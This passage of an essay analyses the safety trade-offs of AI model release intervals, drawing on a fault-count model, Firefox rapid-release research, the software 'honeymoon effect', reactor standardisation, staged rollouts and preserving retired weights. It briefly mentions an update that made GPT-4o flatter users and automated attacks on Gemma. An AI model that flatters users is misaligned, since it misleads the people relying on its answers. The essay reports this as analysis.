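| Basic example | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 14.9 | 21 | 21 |
| Small patches | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 18.4 |
| Full retraining | 40 | 2 | 3 | 11.0 | 47.9 | 147 | 48 |
| Fast detection | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| Slow detection | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6.9 | 39.9 | 75 | 42 |

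Short intervals between releases work best when releases are small patches or when people find faults within days, as they did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Full retraining and slow detection of faults favour longer intervals. The model used here counts all faults equally, regardless of the harm they do, so a single severe fault that takes a year to find could matter more than everything else in the table.

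It also makes every fix wait for the next release. If the developer sends out each fix as soon as it is ready, and fixes add no new faults, the T/2 term disappears. In the basic example, monthly releases then give 18 live faults, compared with 7 for yearly releases. Much of the case for frequent releases is therefore a case for frequent fixes, which don't require a new design.

A further assumption is that old faults survive until someone repairs them. This suits ordinary software better than retrained models, since at most about 7% of the successful attacks on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. Take the extreme case, in which each retraining removes every old fault and brings F new ones, and the developer patches each fault once someone finds it. If people find any given fault at a constant rate, after d months on average, the number left after t months is F × e^(−t/d). The average over a service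 of T months is

F × (d/T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

With F = 20 and d = 3, users face an average of 17.0 faults if the developer retrains every month, 14.6 if every two months and 4.9 if once a year. Keeping each model in service longer always lowers the average here, because each retraining replaces a partly repaired model with an unrepaired one.

Releasing more often can still make a system safer if each new model starts with fewer faults than the last. Suppose the starting number falls by 10% with each release. In the first year, monthly releases would still be worse than a single yearly one, with an average of 10.2 faults against 4.9. In the second year they would be better, with 2.9 against 4.4. But this advantage depends on developers learning something from every release, and it disappears if their methods improve by 10% a year however often they release. Safety regressions also show that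 some new models are worse than their predecessors.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Until 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, which let researchers compare the two schedules in the same product.

Khomh and colleagues studied crash and bug reports for Firefox versions released in 2010 and 2011, before and after the switch to faster releases. After adjusting for how long each version was current, they found no significant difference in the number of bugs reported after release. The median time to fix such a bug fell from 16 days to 6. But when Firefox crashed, it had typically been running for 6 minutes, compared with 11 before the switch. Developers fixed at least half of the reported bugs in nearly all the older versions, but in none of the new ones.

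One engineer said that hard bugs now "get pushed out to later releases". This weakens the main result in favour of speed, because the median repair time includes only bugs that developers fixed. If they fixed the easy bugs and postponed the hard ones, the median would fall even if nobody worked faster.

A fix also helps users only once it reaches them. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) summarises a comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, which found that after the switch to rapid releases, developers fixed issues faster but took longer to include the fixes in a release. Developers can add an urgent patch to a version that is close to release, but *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) warns that such patches may cause new failures.

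Under the old schedule, Mozilla also released minor versions about every four weeks between the yearly ones, mostly to fix bugs. One of the engineers compared their pace to that of the new major releases. The switch therefore sped up new features much more than fixes. Mozilla was changing other things at the same time, including how Firefox used memory, and the engineer was unsure whether the earlier crashes were related to the schedule.

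Mozilla also kept a slow version, the Extended Support Release (ESR), for organisations that wanted stability. It received important security fixes for about a year but no new features. Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014), in *Moving Targets*, compared it with the rapid releases of the same period. The rapid releases had 465 known security flaws. The ESR had 420, all of which also affected the rapid releases, so staying on the slow version spared users about a tenth of the known flaws. After Mozilla switched to rapid releases, the disclosure rate rose from 22 to 30 flaws every six weeks, but the count for a single period ranged from none to more than 70, so the rise may be due to chance.

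This is reassuring about releasing quickly, since rapid releases added an average of 290,000 lines of code, compared with 4,700 for ESR updates. But each rapid release changed only about a tenth of Firefox's code, so it resembles the small patches in the model more than full retraining.

### The honeymoon before attackers catch up

The new code in Firefox probably had flaws that nobody had found yet. On average, only about 3% of a rapid release's known flaws were both in its new code and found while that release was current. *Moving Targets* attributes this to the "honeymoon effect", a delay in finding flaws that Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) had named in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*.

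The 2010 study covered 700 releases of 38 widely used programs and operating systems. The median time from release to the first publicly known flaw that attackers could exploit was 110 days. In 62% of releases, this period was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. The median ratio of the first period to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. If the easiest flaws were found first, the second flaw should have taken longer to find. The researchers' explanation is that attackers need time to learn how a new release works, and that what they learn from one flaw helps them find the next.

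Attackers have a head start on code carried over from earlier releases. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions. Some releases had no honeymoon because they came out with a flaw that was already public. Including these releases lowers the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0. A developer that wants the benefit of unfamiliar code therefore has to check each release for known flaws before shipping it.

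Few old attacks work on a retrained AI model, so it might have an especially long honeymoon before attackers find its first weakness. If that took 110 days, most of the recent Opus versions would already have been replaced as the flagship. But the data on software end in 2008, and attackers can now automate much of the search, as Mitra's four-hour attacks on Gemma showed. When a developer replaces a version, an attacker loses much of what they learned by studying it by hand but can rerun an automated search on the new version.

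The honeymoon also applies only to failures that somebody has to look for. Users run into bad medical advice or flattery from the first day, without trying. For these failures, the usual pattern for software bugs is a better guide. *Moving Targets* cites research in which people found defects at a high rate for the first three months after release and at a much lower rate afterward. If AI versions follow the same pattern, a developer that replaces its flagship every 57 days gives attackers little time to learn each version, but it also keeps its users in the period when accidental failures are most common.

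### One reactor design or many

Nuclear power stations last for decades, and countries have differed in how many designs they built. In France, a single utility, EDF, built long series of nearly identical reactors, while in the United States many companies built a wide variety of designs.

Experience with nuclear reactors was more useful when designs were standardized. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) estimated that the second reactor of a given model cost 12.4% less than the first if the same firm managed the construction of both. Experience with other models brought no such saving and was associated with longer construction times. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) found a similar pattern in how well reactors ran. US plants had a "sizable operating performance penalty", partly because the country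 had adopted several types of reactor.

Neither study measured safety, and a design that is cheap to repeat may not be the safest. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that construction costs rose with the number of nuclear patents, and suggest that they rose because much of the innovation went into making reactors safer. A country that repeats an old design saves money but may miss those improvements, as an airline would if it kept buying second-generation jets.

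A standard fleet can also fail together. During periodic inspections, EDF found cracks in pipe welds in the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water to a reactor in an emergency. France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, reported in 2022 that nobody had seen this problem before in any pressurised water reactor. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* counted 12 of France's 56 reactors out of service for checks or repairs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two series of the same basic design, with 16 reactors between them, were the most affected. ASN saw the episode as a warning that a fault common to many reactors could cause electricity shortages.

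But standardisation also helped EDF work out where to look. After finding cracks in one reactor at Civaux, it checked the other reactor there and then the two of the same series at Chooz. If every reactor had been unique, a single fault would have threatened fewer of them, but EDF would have learned less about the rest from finding it in one.

An AI developer that moves all its users to one flagship model has an even more standardised fleet. If it discovers a serious fault in that model, it has no other version to switch to unless it has kept an older one ready. The older version would ideally come from a separate training run, so that it is less likely to have the same fault.

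A country or a developer can also vary its designs first and standardise later. China was buying reactors from suppliers in four countries when Rothwell (2001) wrote *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*. Rothwell argued that such variety could be a sensible experiment if China then settled on one design, but only if it made a deliberate effort to learn from the differences. That might mean running the plants for a while before choosing. AI developers already produce varied designs, but they usually move users to the newest version without waiting to see which version has the best record.

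### Long-supported versions

An AI developer could combine fast releases with long service by running two tracks, as Firefox does. It could keep replacing its flagship every two months and choose one version a year to support for longer, with fixes but no new abilities. Hospitals and other cautious customers could stay on that version while everyone else moved to newer ones.

This version would not need most of the traffic. With a tenth of ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume for two years, it would handle about 1.8 × 10¹¹ messages, slightly more than a version with all the traffic would handle in 60 days. The two years would also give the developer time to notice harms that take a year to develop. However, the people using this version would go without the improvements in newer ones. If the supported version failed twice as often as the flagship, keeping a tenth of the traffic on it would raise the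 total number of failures by 10%.

Anthropic already keeps its models available for about as long as Mozilla supported a Firefox Extended Support Release, and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. But an available model may have few users, and Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates. A supported version would need a steady group of users and a way to receive fixes.

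Developers can make many fixes with filters or standing instructions, which is less risky than changing a model's weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, warn that even well-meant updates can weaken a model's safety training, and that rechecking everything is often impractical. They propose limiting the updates instead. Their method calculates a region of possible weight values around the model's current ones, within which every version of the model meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. If an update would take the weights outside that region, the method moves them back inside.

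In the release-interval model, this is a way to keep a₀ small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on tasks such as recognising images, classifying hate speech and adapting a model to new languages, where it preserved earlier performance at least as well as existing methods. But the guarantee applies to an average score, so an update could stay inside the region and still introduce a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

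### Staged releases

A developer can release often and still test each version for a long time. When Mozilla moved to six-week releases, each version spent six weeks in each of three trial channels before it reached the public. According to Khomh and colleagues, the channels had roughly 100,000, one million and ten million users, and the final release had more than 100 million. Mozilla could release every six weeks because several versions were moving through the channels at once. An AI developer could likewise test every version for 18 weeks with gradually more users and still release one every 57 days, with two or three in trials at any time.

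Expanding a release to ten times as many users at each stage limits the damage from a fault that a small trial misses. If a kind of failure never occurs in one stage, the rule of three implies that the expected number of cases in the next is probably no more than about 30, provided the next stage has ten times as many users and lasts as long. If Mozilla had gone straight from 100,000 users to 100 million, that upper limit would have been about 3,000.

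This calculation assumes that people notice every failure and that early users resemble later ones. The earliest Firefox channel consisted mainly of developers and other contributors, who use a browser differently from most people. Volunteers who enjoy trying new versions of an AI model may be less likely than other users to depend on it emotionally or to believe a wrong answer. The results also looked good when OpenAI tried the flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, so a developer needs to decide in advance which harms to measure at each stage. The delay would also apply to safety improvements that need new weights, which would reach most users 18 weeks later unless the developer had a faster route for urgent fixes.

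### Records and weights that outlast a version

Public databases recorded which Firefox versions each flaw affected, so *Moving Targets* could show that the browser's two tracks shared most of their flaws. The bug reports that Khomh and colleagues used did not name the version, so they had to infer it from linked crash reports. If a crash had occurred in several versions, they attributed the bug to the oldest.

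AI developers could avoid this problem by recording the exact version and product settings with every incident. After confirming a failure, they could also run the same request on earlier versions and note whether the fault was new, inherited, or absent for a time before returning. After several releases, these notes would show how many faults of each kind usually carry over. An assessor could then use data instead of guesswork to decide how much to discount an old version's record.

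Such comparisons require the old weights. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for "ongoing and comparative studies". It hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point. Serving them all continuously would be expensive, but running a stored model for a few days to repeat tests should cost far less. So far, outside researchers can request access to the retired Claude Opus 3, but Anthropic has not committed to offering the same access to every later model.
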